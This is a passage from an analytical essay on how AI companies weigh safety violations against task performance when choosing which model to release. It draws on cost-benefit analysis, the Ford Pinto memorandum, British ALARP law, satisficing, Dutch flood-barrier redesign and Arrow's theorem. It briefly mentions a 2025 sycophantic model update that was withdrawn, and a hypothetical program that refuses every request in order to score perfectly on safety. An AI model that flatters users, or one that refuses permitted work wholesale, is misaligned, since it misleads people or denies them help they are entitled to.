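The choice of scale can change the result. The earlier calculation gave safety a weight of 0.6 and ran each scale from the worst of the three models to the best. An analyst could just as naturally run both scales from 0 to 100, so that a model with 4% violations gets 0.96 for safety and a task score of 80 counts as 0.8. A different model then wins, even though the weights are the same.

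| Model | Total with scales from worst to best model | Total with scales from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.86 |

On the wider scale, the gap between 1% and 4% becomes very small, so each percentage point of violations is worth 1.5 points of task score instead of 10. With either scale, the company could truthfully report that safety received 60% of the weight.

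Weights can also come from a default. Suppose the company tests coding, mathematics, writing and safety, and averages the four results. Safety then has a weight of 0.25 that nobody chose, and the weight would fall if someone added another coding test. Finkel gives a medical example of a default weight, using amniocentesis, a prenatal test that carries some risk of miscarriage. A guideline that recommends the test from the mother's age at which the chance of finding a disorder exceeds the chance of miscarriage treats the two outcomes as equally bad. When he redraws the graph of the two risks for people who consider one outcome five times as bad as the other, the recommended age changes.

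The choice of which options to compare can determine the result before anyone scores them. A comparison of models A, B and C leaves out the options of training B for another month or releasing B to only a few hundred customers. Model A may be the best of the three and still be worse than either omitted option.

A baseline is whatever the analyst compares an option with. If the company's current model breaks rules in 6% of tests, B is an improvement on it, but compared with releasing nothing, every violation by B is an added harm. By choosing a baseline, the analyst can also decide who starts out with a right to something. As Kelman points out, people usually demand far more to give up something they consider theirs than they would pay to acquire it. A company could ask users how much they would pay to keep their conversations out of its training data, or how much they would need to be paid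 to allow the company to use them. The second question, which assumes that users start out with the right to those conversations, will probably produce a much higher figure.

A table of single numbers can hide uncertainty. Suppose testers ask model C for help with a biological weapon 200 times and it refuses every time. They could record a failure rate of 0%, but a model that helped in 1.5% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 200 requests. Whether to enter 0%, 1.5% or something in between depends on how cautious the company wants to be about that particular harm, which statistics can't determine.

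Finally, somebody decides whom to ask and which answers to allow. Companies can easily survey their paying customers, but not the strangers whom a customer might harass with the model's help. If raters must say which of two replies is better, those who find both unacceptable still have to pick one, and the analysts have changed their answers much as the Roskill Commission changed the homeowners' answers.

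### What disclosure and sensitivity analysis can repair

The usual reply is sensitivity analysis, which works well for some of these points. If A ranks first under all the weights, scales, baselines and failure rates the analysts try, nobody needs to settle the disputes over them. If B ranks first under the wider scale, the company learns that its recommendation depends on a choice of scale it may not have noticed.

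But analysts can vary only a small part of their assumptions. The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* introduces an essay in which Finkel discusses 65 value-laden decisions in policy analysis. If each had just two defensible answers, there would be about 37 billion billion combinations. Somebody has to choose which few to test, and that choice can also hide a judgment. More seriously, rerunning the analysis will not capture harms nobody measured, options nobody listed or people nobody asked. The critics' case is much stronger for these omissions than for weights and scales, which get most of the attention.

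Disclosure can cover some of the omissions. Finkel suggests replacing the claim that a regulation is the best course of action with plainer statements, such as that other options would save more lives and still be worth their cost, or that different controls would save more young people and fewer old ones. *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* similarly proposes that advisers state social goals as separate premises and offer several sets of policies based on different values. An AI company's analysts could report that A is best if a percentage point of violations is worth more than about 7 points of task score, and B is best if it is worth less.

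Brian Mannix of George Washington University, by contrast, defends cost-benefit analysis in the same Hastings Center collection as a largely objective way of learning what the public values. That reasonably describes a survey or a wage study on its own, but it is less convincing as a description of the whole analysis, because the public did not choose the options or the baseline. Schwenkenbecher, Heesen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Why We Cannot Separate Evidence From Values in Public Policy*, arguing that value commitments, rarely made explicit, also influence which evidence people use. If so, even a careful list of premises will be incomplete.

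### Fitted weights and unexamined defaults

Analysts sometimes hide value judgments deliberately. In 1945 Congress pressed the US Army Corps of Engineers to justify a dam in Maryland that the Corps had earlier rejected. According to Lohmann, the Corps took only a few days to raise the ratio of benefits to costs from 0.37 to 1.5, by adding figures for better water supply, less pollution and extra power downstream.

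The Corps rejected the dam, Congress objected, and the estimated benefits then quadrupled. That sequence suggests the Corps was working backwards from a desired result, though the new figures alone would not show this and the benefits may have been real.

A table comparing AI models can hide a value judgment, deliberately or not, if the company presents the result as a technical finding. A manager who has already announced the launch of model B might ask an analyst to keep lowering the safety weight until B scores highest. Another team might weight four test results equally because an old spreadsheet did, and also end up with B.

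To tell which of these happened, outsiders need the history of the table. Dated drafts would show whether the team set the weights before or after it saw the scores, and whether it threw away versions in which B lost. It also helps to know when the company committed to a launch date. A team that has used the same average for years, including in decisions that disappointed its managers, probably did not fit it to this decision. Outsiders can also look at how the team responds when someone points out the problem, because people who made an honest mistake should be willing to correct it even if A then wins.

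A pattern of choices in one direction is weaker evidence of intent than it may seem, because the choices are rarely independent. If five choices were independent and each was equally likely to favour model A or model B, all five would favour B only one time in 32. But a team that has spent years measuring capability carefully and safety roughly may favour the more capable model at every step without intending to.

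Bad defaults and weights fitted to a preferred result need different remedies. A reviewer can catch a bad default by asking where each number came from, but an analyst who has fitted the weights can always invent reasons for them. Fixing the weights before anyone sees the scores makes such fitting harder.

### Ford's price for a life

Both critics and defenders of trade-off methods can find support in *Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires*, a 1973 Ford Motor Company memorandum. It compared the cost of parts that would reduce fuel leaks in rollovers with the value of the deaths, injuries and damage the parts would prevent. The American magazine Mother Jones reprinted the figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

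| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The costs were almost 2.8 times the benefits, so by this reckoning the parts were not worth fitting.

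Ford's $200,000 figure is close to one from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which estimated in 1972 that a traffic death cost society $200,725. Mother Jones' *What's Your Life Worth?* attributes $173,300 of that total, or 86%, to lost future productivity. Another $10,000 is for the victim's pain and suffering, and the magazine could find nobody at Ford or in the government who could explain where that number came from. Viscusi instead traces Ford's figure to the sums that courts awarded to the families of people killed in accidents. The regulator is the more likely source because the two figures are so close. But court awards also consist mainly of lost income, so in either case Ford's analysts valued a person's life mostly by what that person would have earned.

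The memorandum became famous because of the Pinto, a small Ford whose fuel tank could leak and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had delayed cheap improvements for eight years because of an internal cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. In the version many people remember, Ford calculated that paying the families of dead Pinto drivers would cost less than fixing the car.

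The memorandum contains no such calculation. Ford prepared it for NHTSA to support its objections to a proposed rule on fuel leaks. It covered rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and vehicles from all manufacturers, not just Pintos. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz found that it did not deal with Ford's legal liability. It also came too late to have influenced the car in the best-known lawsuit. The Pinto went into production in 1970, and the crash that injured 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw and killed the driver happened in 1972.

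In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) argue that nobody at Ford ever decided to sell an unsafe car. They describe the Pinto as the result of routine work by separate parts of the company. If they are right, unexamined habits did more harm than any written calculation. Still, the popular account is right that Ford used a price on human life to argue against a safety rule.

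Even an estimate of how dangerous the Pinto was depends on a choice of measure. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports figures that Schwartz collected. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, slightly fewer than the 7.3 for small cars in general. But in another comparison, its death rate in rear-end accidents with fire was about 22% higher than that of other small cars. Ford's defenders and critics could each cite an accurate figure to support their side.

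Critics of trade-off methods can say that the memorandum took a moral judgment about the value of a life from a government table, multiplied it by 180 and presented the product as a fact about costs. Defenders can point out that anyone with the memorandum can redo the calculation. If the other figures stay the same, the parts become worthwhile once a death is valued at more than about $689,000, or about $566,000 if the value of an injury rises in proportion. The Department of Transportation's $9.1 million would have been roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices, well above either threshold. Viscusi criticizes the memorandum on these grounds, and thinks that Ford was right to do the analysis but badly wrong about the value of a life. If Ford had told the regulator only that the parts were not worthwhile, Viscusi would have had no figure to criticize.

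Disclosing a judgment does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider it. In the same year, the engineer Edward Ivey wrote a similar analysis of fuel fires for General Motors (GM), also using $200,000 per death. He warned that a human fatality was "really beyond value, subjectively", but he did not change the calculation to reflect this, and concluded that preventing the fires was worth about $2.20 per new car.

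Companies also have reason to fear this kind of openness. Viscusi gave almost 700 jury-eligible people different versions of a hypothetical case. In the main versions, a carmaker had declined to spend $40 million on a design change that would have prevented ten expected deaths. When the company had done no cost-benefit analysis, 85% of participants wanted to punish it, and the median award was $1 million. The median rose to $3.5 million when the company had done an analysis that valued each life at $800,000, and to $10 million when it had used the regulator's own figure of $3 million. Viscusi suspects that participants started from the company's value for a life and felt that the penalty should exceed it. The median fell back to $1 million when the company explained how similar studies had led it to make other safety improvements.

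These cases were imaginary, but real juries had also punished carmakers severely after seeing such analyses. Viscusi thinks this helps explain why GM seems not to have systematically studied the faulty ignition switches that led to its 2014 recalls. If an AI company records that it accepted four times as many safety violations to gain 20 points in task score, it would give a future plaintiff the same kind of evidence.

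He proposes letting a company use a properly conducted analysis in its own defence, but barring plaintiffs from introducing it against the company. That might encourage more companies to do the analysis, but it would also let each company decide whether a jury saw the price it had put on a life.

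## The case for limits, judgment and redesign instead of weighing

Some philosophers reject the assumption, usually made by people who argue about the right price for a life, that lives and money belong on the same scale. Joseph Raz argued that refusing to trade a friendship for money is part of what it means to value the friendship. Someone who names a price for betraying a friend, however high, has already failed as a friend. Similarly, a developer who respects patients' refusal to have the health chatbot trained on their private messages doesn't ask how much extra accuracy would make up for ignoring that refusal.

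Designers still have to choose something, so those who reject weighing need other ways to decide.

### Six ways to handle a value conflict

In *Design for values*, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel sorts the approaches under four slogans: "only the best", "good enough", "think again" and "try harder". The first covers three methods, and the others cover one each.

| Method | What designers do | Main difficulty |
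|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Price every effect in money | People dispute the prices |
| Direct trade-offs | Decide how much of one value makes up for a loss of another | Some losses may have no adequate compensation |
| Maximin | Choose the option whose lowest score is highest | A tiny loss can outweigh a huge gain |
| Satisficing ("good enough") | Set a minimum for each value and accept any option that meets them all | Several options may pass, or none |
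| Judgment ("think again") | Reconsider what each value requires | Designers may water a value down |
| Innovation ("try harder") | Create a new option | The attempt may fail or cause new problems |

Maximin and a weighted sum can favour different designs. Van de Poel scores three designs on privacy and explainability, with a weight of 3 on privacy and 2 on explainability. Design X gets 5 for privacy and 1 for explainability, Y gets 3 for both, and Z gets 2 and 5. The totals are 17 for X, 15 for Y and 16 for Z, so the weighted sum favours X despite its low explainability. Maximin ranks each design by its lowest score, so it favours Y. But if engineers raised Y's privacy score to 5 and its explainability score fell to 2.9, maximin would rank the new version below the old one.

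Unlike satisficing, judgment and innovation, maximin still needs a common scale, because people must judge whether a score of 2 for privacy is worse than a score of 3 for explainability.

### A limit in place of a weight

The American economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in the 1950s, which means setting a standard for what is good enough and accepting an option that meets it, without looking for the best. If several options pass, people need another rule to choose among them. For the three language models, the company could set a maximum rate of rule-breaking and release the most capable model that meets it.

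| Maximum rate of violations | Models that pass | Model released |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | A | A |
| 3% | A and C | C |
| 4% | A, B and C | B |

With a limit, nobody has to set a weight, and a limit of 3% selects the compromise model C, which no weights could rank first in the earlier calculation. But choosing the limit requires a value judgment, just as choosing a weight did, because a limit of 4% would select B instead.

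When someone picks a number to get the result they want, it may be harder to notice if the number is a limit than if it is a weight. "B meets our safety standard" sounds like a fact about B, even if a manager who wanted to release B set the standard at 4% after seeing the results. The same problem arises when developers build limits into a model's training or promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

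Engineers faced this difficulty when governments banned CFCs, the gases that once cooled household refrigerators. Among the possible replacements, gases with more hydrogen broke down sooner in the atmosphere but burned more easily. In 1987 two engineers charted which gases were acceptable. They took their limits on toxicity and flammability from published safety codes, and their environmental limit required only that each molecule contain at least one hydrogen atom. Of the main candidates, only HFC 134a passed every test, and the industry preferred it. Environmental groups argued that the environmental limit was too lenient, because flammable gases would warm the climate much less.

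A limit is easier to defend if it comes from outside the decision, such as from a law or an obligation the company already had. Even then, limits vary widely between societies. *Dikes and Dams, Thick with Politics* (Bijker, 2007) compares flood defences in the Netherlands and the United States. Dutch law set a standard of one failure in 10,000 years for the coastal works built after a disastrous flood in 1953. American engineers followed a professional norm, without legal force, of designing levees for a flood expected once in 100 years. Because the Dutch parliament had voted on its limit, citizens knew whom to hold responsible for it.

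Limits also create sharp boundaries that the evidence may not support. If model C's true violation rate is exactly 3% and testers repeat the test with 1,000 new conversations, C will exceed a 3% limit nearly half the time. The limit would also exclude a model that broke the rules in 3.1% of tests and scored 95 on work tasks, while C passed with a score of 70, and most people would at least want to discuss that result.

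### Safety before everything else

A company could try to avoid choosing a number by giving safety strict priority, so that any gain in safety outranks every gain in usefulness. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering, because a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Task scores would matter only among models with exactly the same violation rate. If testers measured that rate to a hundredth of a percentage point, ties would be rare, and usefulness would almost never affect which model the company chose.

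In the extreme case, a program that answered every question with "I can't help with that" would break none of the company's rules about harmful content, so it would beat all three models. The company could add a rule against needless refusals, but it would then have to decide how many refusals were as bad as one harmful answer.

A limit gives safety the same absolute priority, but only up to a point. This fits one explanation of why people refuse certain trades, which is that they have a duty to provide some minimum of the value and may bargain only over what lies above it. With a 4% limit, the company would reject a model that broke the rules in 5% of tests, however high its task score. But it would have no reason to prefer a rate of 1% to one of 4%, even if the improvement required giving up almost nothing.

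### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law deals with this gap by adding a cost test to the limit. Employers must reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, takes its definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment against the National Coal Board. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if the risk is insignificant compared with that sacrifice, a "gross disproportion" between the two.

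The limit comes from a separate part of the framework. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major accident hazards, refers to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations that divided risks into three regions. Risks in the highest region are unacceptable, while those in the lowest are small enough that regulators usually ask for nothing more. Owners must keep reducing risks in the middle region until further measures would be grossly disproportionate. *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* sets a similar pair of tests for Britain's spaceflight regulator, which must be satisfied that risks are as low as reasonably practicable and must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

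Ford's 1973 memorandum shows how much the choice of cost test can matter. It put the costs at almost 2.8 times the benefits. Under the British test, Ford would have had to show that these costs were grossly disproportionate to the benefits, not just higher.

A company could apply the same idea to its language models. Suppose it treats any violation rate above 5% as unacceptable, and values each percentage point of violations at 5 points of task score. All three models are below the limit. Choosing A instead of B gives up 20 points of task score for a safety gain worth 15, so an ordinary comparison favours B. Under the ALARP test, the company would have to choose A unless it could show that losing 20 points was grossly disproportionate to gaining 15, which would be hard.

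The British rule still involves weighing, but it favours safety in close cases and makes the owner justify not reducing risk further. Its weak point is that "gross" has no set meaning. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* notes that the disproportion must always be gross, but that HSE's guidelines do not define the term. Inspectors can look at what others have done in comparable situations, which helps more in an old industry like mining than in AI. HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors in 2025, but said it did not intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk.

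The rule is also an imperfect fit for AI because the 1949 judgment concerned a sacrifice made by the owner. When a company makes a model less capable, users bear part of the loss, and some may have relied on the model for their own safety.

### Thinking again about what a value requires

Values often conflict only because of how designers have defined them. In that case, designers may be able to remove the conflict by asking why each value matters.

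Van de Poel gives the example of NarxCare, an American system that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. A patient called Kathryn could not get opioids because of her high score, which probably reflected medicine for her pets. A system that explained its scores might have exposed the mistake, but explanations can also reveal personal information. This kind of explanation conflicts with privacy if privacy means never collecting personal data, but the two may be compatible if privacy means using data only with a person's consent.

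The refrigerator makers eventually resolved their conflict in a similar way. They had taken safety to mean that the coolant must not burn. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and a German certification body approved the refrigerator as safe. Other European manufacturers followed, now taking safety to mean a low risk of explosion from the whole refrigerator, which they could achieve by keeping the amount of flammable gas small.

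The new definition was arguably better, because people care whether their refrigerator explodes, not about the chemistry of its coolant. But a company can use the same kind of argument to excuse a weaker standard. Suppose three-quarters of model B's violations are crude jokes. If the company decides, whether for good reasons or for convenience, that crude jokes are not a safety matter, B's violation rate falls from 4% to 1%, and its conflict with A may disappear.

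Outsiders can't recalculate a judgment about what safety means the way they can a weighted total. But they can ask whether the company applied the new definition to all three models, and whether it would have accepted a definition that helped A. The refrigerator makers had another advantage, since an independent body had tested the product.

### Six conditions for overriding a value

Medical ethics offers a more structured form of judgment called principlism, which starts from principles such as avoiding harm and respecting people's choices. When two principles conflict, a decision-maker may override one of them only under six conditions, which Sanderson and colleagues apply to AI:

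1. There is a stronger justification for the value that takes priority than for the one it overrides.
2. Overriding the value has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The infringement is as small as the purpose allows.
5. The decision-maker minimises the harmful effects.
6. The people affected receive impartial treatment.

The bank that wants images of customers' faces to improve its identity checks could get half the gain in accuracy from a deep neural network that uses speech alone. If that would stop most impostors, the bank probably fails the third condition, because it has an alternative that takes less private information. If it does need the images, the fourth condition might require it to delete them once it has extracted the measurements it uses. The bank would have trouble meeting the sixth condition if the system often locked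 out customers from one ethnic group.

A weighted score does not require the bank to look for a less intrusive design or to protect the outweighed value. But Sanderson and colleagues object that the conditions leave much to developers' judgment. One team might justify a decision by its total benefits, while another might give priority to the people worst off, and both could claim to have met the first condition. Doctors interpret such principles within a profession that has shared goals, a long history and ways of holding its members to account, whereas AI developers have much less of this to guide them.

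Reviewers can check some of the conditions more easily than others. For example, the bank's records should show whether it tested the speech-only system, but they are less likely to settle whether security is a strong enough reason to collect face data.

### When neither option is better

Sometimes two acceptable options remain and nobody can make a convincing case for either. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options may be "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

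Suppose the company's managers can't decide between models A and B. If the two were equal, any small improvement to A would make it better than B, such as raising its score from 60 to 61. But the managers would probably still be torn, which suggests the models aren't equal. The models are still comparable, because the managers would easily reject a version of A that scored 5.

For example, suppose any safety weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, and model A ranks higher than B above 0.5 and lower below it. Raising A's task score to 61 moves the dividing line only to about 0.49, so reasonable people can still disagree about which model is better. An analyst who uses a single weight will miss this disagreement, because a single weight always produces a winner or an exact tie.

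Philosophers disagree about whether parity exists. The managers may instead not know which model is better, or "better" may be too vague to settle the case. The difference matters in practice because further research can help if the managers lack knowledge, but not if the models are on a par. When options are on a par, Chang thinks people should commit to one. The commitment gives them a new reason to act, much as a promise does. It counts only when the ordinary reasons don't settle the choice, so a company could not use it to justify choosing a model that failed its safety limit.

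It also matters who makes the commitment. A social media company torn between a news feed that shows users opposing opinions and one that matches their views could let each user choose. Letting users choose would be a poor solution for model B if its violations harmed people who had never used it.

A company could declare two models on a par just to end an argument. Outsiders can watch what the company does next, though they can't check the claim with a calculation. If it chooses A because it is "committed to safety", then six months later picks the riskier of two similar models because it is "committed to usefulness", the first commitment probably meant little.

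### A dam that opens

Engineers can sometimes ease a conflict by building something that was not among the original options. Bijker reports that the 1953 flood in the Netherlands drowned 1,835 people. The government planned to close off several sea inlets, including the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary with valuable shellfish beds and tidal flats. By the end of 1973, workers had finished 5 km of a 9 km dam across it.

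Fishermen had objected from the start, because a closed dam would have destroyed their oyster and mussel beds. Environmentalists later joined them. They wanted to leave the estuary open and raise the dykes around it. A protest group estimated that the dam would cost 2 billion guilders, including damage, and that higher dykes would cost 600 million, according to Zeeuwse Ankers' *Oosterschelde barrier*. Supporters of the dam replied that only full closure would make the area completely safe.

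In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close during storms. A government committee recommended such a barrier in March 1974. Most cabinet ministers still preferred a closed dam that November, but they relented when some colleagues threatened to resign. The cabinet therefore chose the barrier partly because it was a compromise that kept the government together.

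The finished barrier has 62 steel gates between concrete piers. It did not remove the conflict, because a closed dam would have been safer and higher dykes would have disturbed the estuary less. It was also expensive, with an estimated cost of 3.42 billion guilders in the Dutch public works ministry's 1981 brochure, *The storm surge barrier in the Eastern Scheldt*. Larger openings would have preserved more of the tide, but the government had set a cost limit, so the engineers planned for an average tidal range of 2.7 metres, 77% of the original.

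Environmental damage continued after the barrier opened in 1986. De Vet, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) report that the barrier and the dams built with it reduced the water flowing through the estuary by 30%. The weaker tides left the channels short of sediment, and the tidal flats where migrating birds feed have eroded ever since, although the erosion has slowed by about 30%. Wageningen Marine Research's *Sand nourishment* describes how the government has had to take sand from the channels to protect these feeding grounds. Still, the estuary has kept its tides and salt water, which a closed dam would have removed.

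### When redesign becomes an excuse

Redesign also takes time, and people remain exposed to the original danger in the meantime. The closed dam would have been finished in about 1978, eight years before the barrier. One opponent complained in parliament that the government was offering less safety, later and for more money.

The Dutch government took steps to keep the search for a better design from becoming an excuse for delay. The committee's version would have taken until about 1990, so the government required a design that was technically feasible, stayed within a cost limit and would be ready by 1985. Workers also raised the dykes around the estuary to give people some protection in the meantime. The barrier was finished a year late, but the deadline had ruled out the much longer wait for the committee's version.

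An AI company that promises a safer model should meet similar conditions. If it keeps selling model B while it looks for a model that is both safer and more capable, its users and the public carry the risk of failure. If it withdraws B or releases A in the meantime, it has a stronger reason to finish the work. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in 2025, users went back to an earlier version while the company worked out what went wrong.

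Some problems do not have a technical solution. Van de Poel warns that innovation can lead to a "technological fix". For example, a company might spend a year improving its filters against harassment when the real problem is that it keeps selling access to a customer who harasses people.

Companies can also create their own dilemmas. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that many moral conflicts result from earlier bad decisions, such as cuts to health budgets that left governments with fewer options when the pandemic came. Similarly, a company that announces a launch date before it has tested its models may have to choose among A, B and C only because it left no time to train a better model.

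## Whether scores on different values can be combined without arbitrary choices

Limits can rule out some options and redesign can sometimes add a better one, but a company may still have several acceptable models and have to release just one. It then has to combine separate results on safety and capability into a single ranking. In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that restricts the ways to do this.

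### Arrow's theorem

Arrow was studying how to combine voters' rankings. Suppose one voter ranks three options X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so majority voting produces a cycle with no winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Earlier writers had mostly examined one voting rule at a time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Arrow instead listed properties that a good rule should have and showed that no rule has all of them when there are at least two voters and at least three options.

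In *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013) restate the theorem for design, with criteria replacing voters and designs replacing candidates.

| Condition | For voters | For design criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever the voters' rankings are | The rule works however the designs perform on each criterion |
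| Ordering | The result is a complete ranking without circles | The same |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y | If X is better than Y on every criterion, X ranks above Y |
| Independence | The order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two | The order of X and Y depends only on how those two perform |
| Non-dictatorship | No one voter always decides | No one criterion always decides |

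Suppose a rule compares models using only their rankings on two criteria, safety and capability, and puts model X above model Y when X is safer and Y is more capable. A third model, Z, is worse than Y on both criteria but more capable than X. The rule puts Y above Z because Y is better on both criteria. To avoid a circular ranking, it must also put X above Z.

X is safer than Z, but Z is more capable. By the independence condition, Y cannot affect how X and Z compare, so the rule must rank X above Z whenever they differ in this way. Repeating the argument with other pairs shows that the rule must rank the safer model higher in every such conflict, which makes safety a dictator. If the rule had ranked Y above X instead, capability would have been the dictator. Ranking X and Y as equal does not avoid a dictator, because Y still ranks above Z, so X must too.

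The theorem rules out a general procedure, but a company can still make a sound choice in a particular case. If one model is best on every criterion, the company can simply choose it. *Impossible by design?* (McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan, 2017) similarly argues that no procedure always gives a team a fair ranking, but that a fair ranking may well exist for the team's actual preferences. Generality still has some value for a single decision, because an analyst who varies the inputs to check for errors needs a rule that also works for the varied inputs.

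From best to worst, the models in the running example rank A, C, B on safety and B, C, A on task score, so in every pair one model is safer and the other is more capable. A rule that meets the independence condition, uses only these rankings, and treats both criteria and all models alike must therefore rank all three equally. To prefer A, the company needs something more, such as the size of the gaps between scores or a judgment that safety matters more.

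### A dispute among engineers

Engineers have argued since the 1990s about whether any of this applies to them. George Hazelrigg argued in 1996 that it does. Jacobs and colleagues report that he called two popular methods for building customers' wishes into a product "logically inconsistent", because a group of customers has no combined satisfaction to maximise.

Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem applies only indirectly, because engineers combine criteria rather than votes and explicitly compare degrees of preference, which Arrow's voters cannot do. They also argued that for nearly every engineering requirement, less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. If the options can be lined up so that preference on each criterion has one peak and falls on either side of it, preferences are "single-peaked"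 and majority voting produces no cycles.

The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that choosing among designs on several criteria has the same structure as choosing among candidates with several voters, so Arrow's impossibility theorem applies in full. Gaertner (2018) supports Franssen in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* with a counterexample involving four designs of increasing power, *a* to *d*.

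| Criterion | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Weight (less is better) | a, b, c, d |
| Power for its weight (more is better) | c, b, d, a |
| Cost (less is better) | d, a, b, c |

Each criterion is as simple as Scott and Antonsson require. But *a* beats *b* on weight and cost, *b* beats *d* on weight and power-to-weight ratio, and *d* beats *a* on cost and power-to-weight ratio. This is Condorcet's circle again, so simple criteria don't guarantee single-peaked preferences. The counterexample uses only rankings, so it doesn't affect their other argument, which relies on their claim that engineers have more than rankings.

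Jacobs and colleagues attribute part of the dispute to the two sides addressing different problems. Hazelrigg was combining the preferences of different people, while Scott and Antonsson were combining a design's performance on different criteria. McComb and colleagues instead distinguish between stages of a project. Early on, team members are in the position of Arrow's voters because they disagree about which criteria matter and how to measure them. Once they agree on the criteria, McComb and colleagues think Arrow's theorem no longer applies.

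By that standard, an AI company can still be at the early stage even very late in its schedule. If the head of safety counts crude jokes as violations and the head of product does not, they disagree about what model B's 4% violation rate means, and scoring the models more carefully will not resolve that disagreement.

How much the theorem matters in practice seems to depend on the rule used. The Borda count gives options points for their place in each ranking. It violates the independence condition, but this rarely affects the top options, according to work by Dym, Wood and Scott cited by McComb and colleagues. Collopy's *Pugh controlled convergence and social choice theory* examined a method in which engineers mark each design as better or worse than a reference design. In about a third of cases, the choice either depended on the arbitrary reference design or was wrong.

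*Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Engineering Design* argues that breaking the independence condition is not always a mistake. A new option can reveal something about the existing ones. If a rival releases a model that scores 80 with hardly any violations, the company learns that model B's 4% violation rate was avoidable, and may reasonably think less of B.

### What kind of numbers the scores are

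Scott and Antonsson's main argument depends on the type of scale used for the scores. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as first, second and third. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the gaps between scores also have meaning. A ratio scale, such as kilograms, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing weighs twice as much as another.

Scores on two criteria are comparable if people can relate an amount on one to an amount on the other. Jacobs and colleagues collect results by several economists on which kinds of scores allow a rule to meet Arrow's conditions.

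| Scale | Criteria not comparable | Criteria comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Impossible | Possible |
| Interval | Impossible | Possible |
| Ratio | Impossible, unless no score is negative | Possible |

Measuring each criterion more precisely is therefore usually not enough to combine the scores. A company could know its violation rates and task scores to several decimal places and still have no basis for adding them together.

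Capability scores are probably not on a ratio scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of capability. Scores rise slowly when a test is far too hard for a model, faster in the middle, and slowly again near 100%. On this curve, going from 80% to 90% takes twice as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%. An analyst who treats every 10-point gain as equal is measuring completed tasks, which may be what customers pay for, rather than capability.

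Researchers can estimate the underlying capability from such curves. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives such estimates as an example of an interval scale, because their zero point is arbitrary. But *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes the objection that researchers could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, and a suitably adjusted model would fit the test results equally well. If so, the sizes of the gaps between estimates are also partly a convention.

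Incidents are four times as frequent at a 4% violation rate as at a 1% rate, but they don't necessarily do four times as much harm. The company cares about harm, which also depends on what the incidents are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines whether the severity scales in safety benchmarks can be used for more than ranking, and points to scores based on chains of proxies that the benchmark's makers assume are valid without justifying the assumption.

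Even the order of models on safety can be uncertain. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks described as measuring the same capability mostly agreed, but those described as measuring the same safety concept did not. A concept such as harmlessness may have several parts that vary separately, so the paper does not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. A company that calls A its safest model needs to say which test it used, because A might rank last on a different one.

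The exception for ratio scales looks promising, because neither violation rates nor task scores can be negative. It works by multiplying or dividing scores instead of adding them. If the company divides each model's task score by its violation rate, A gets 60, C about 23 and B 20. The company doesn't have to choose the ends of a scale, and changing the units would not affect the order.

But the company could equally well measure safety by the share of tests in which a model breaks no rule, which is 99% for A, 96% for B and 97% for C. If it multiplies those figures by the task scores, B gets 76.8, C 67.9 and A 59.4, which reverses the order. Both versions use ratio scales and the same test results. With the division, a model that never broke a rule would also come first even if it could do almost nothing.

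The remaining issue is whether the criteria are comparable. A company makes them comparable when it decides that a percentage point of violations is worth 10 points of task score, and it can then legitimately use a weighted sum. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that engineers can often do this for every criterion. A trade-off may hold only within a range, since no cost saving makes up for a part so weak that it breaks. People also refuse to trade some moral values at all. Jacobs and colleagues add that converting every criterion to a scale from 0 to 1 only moves the problem to the conversion.

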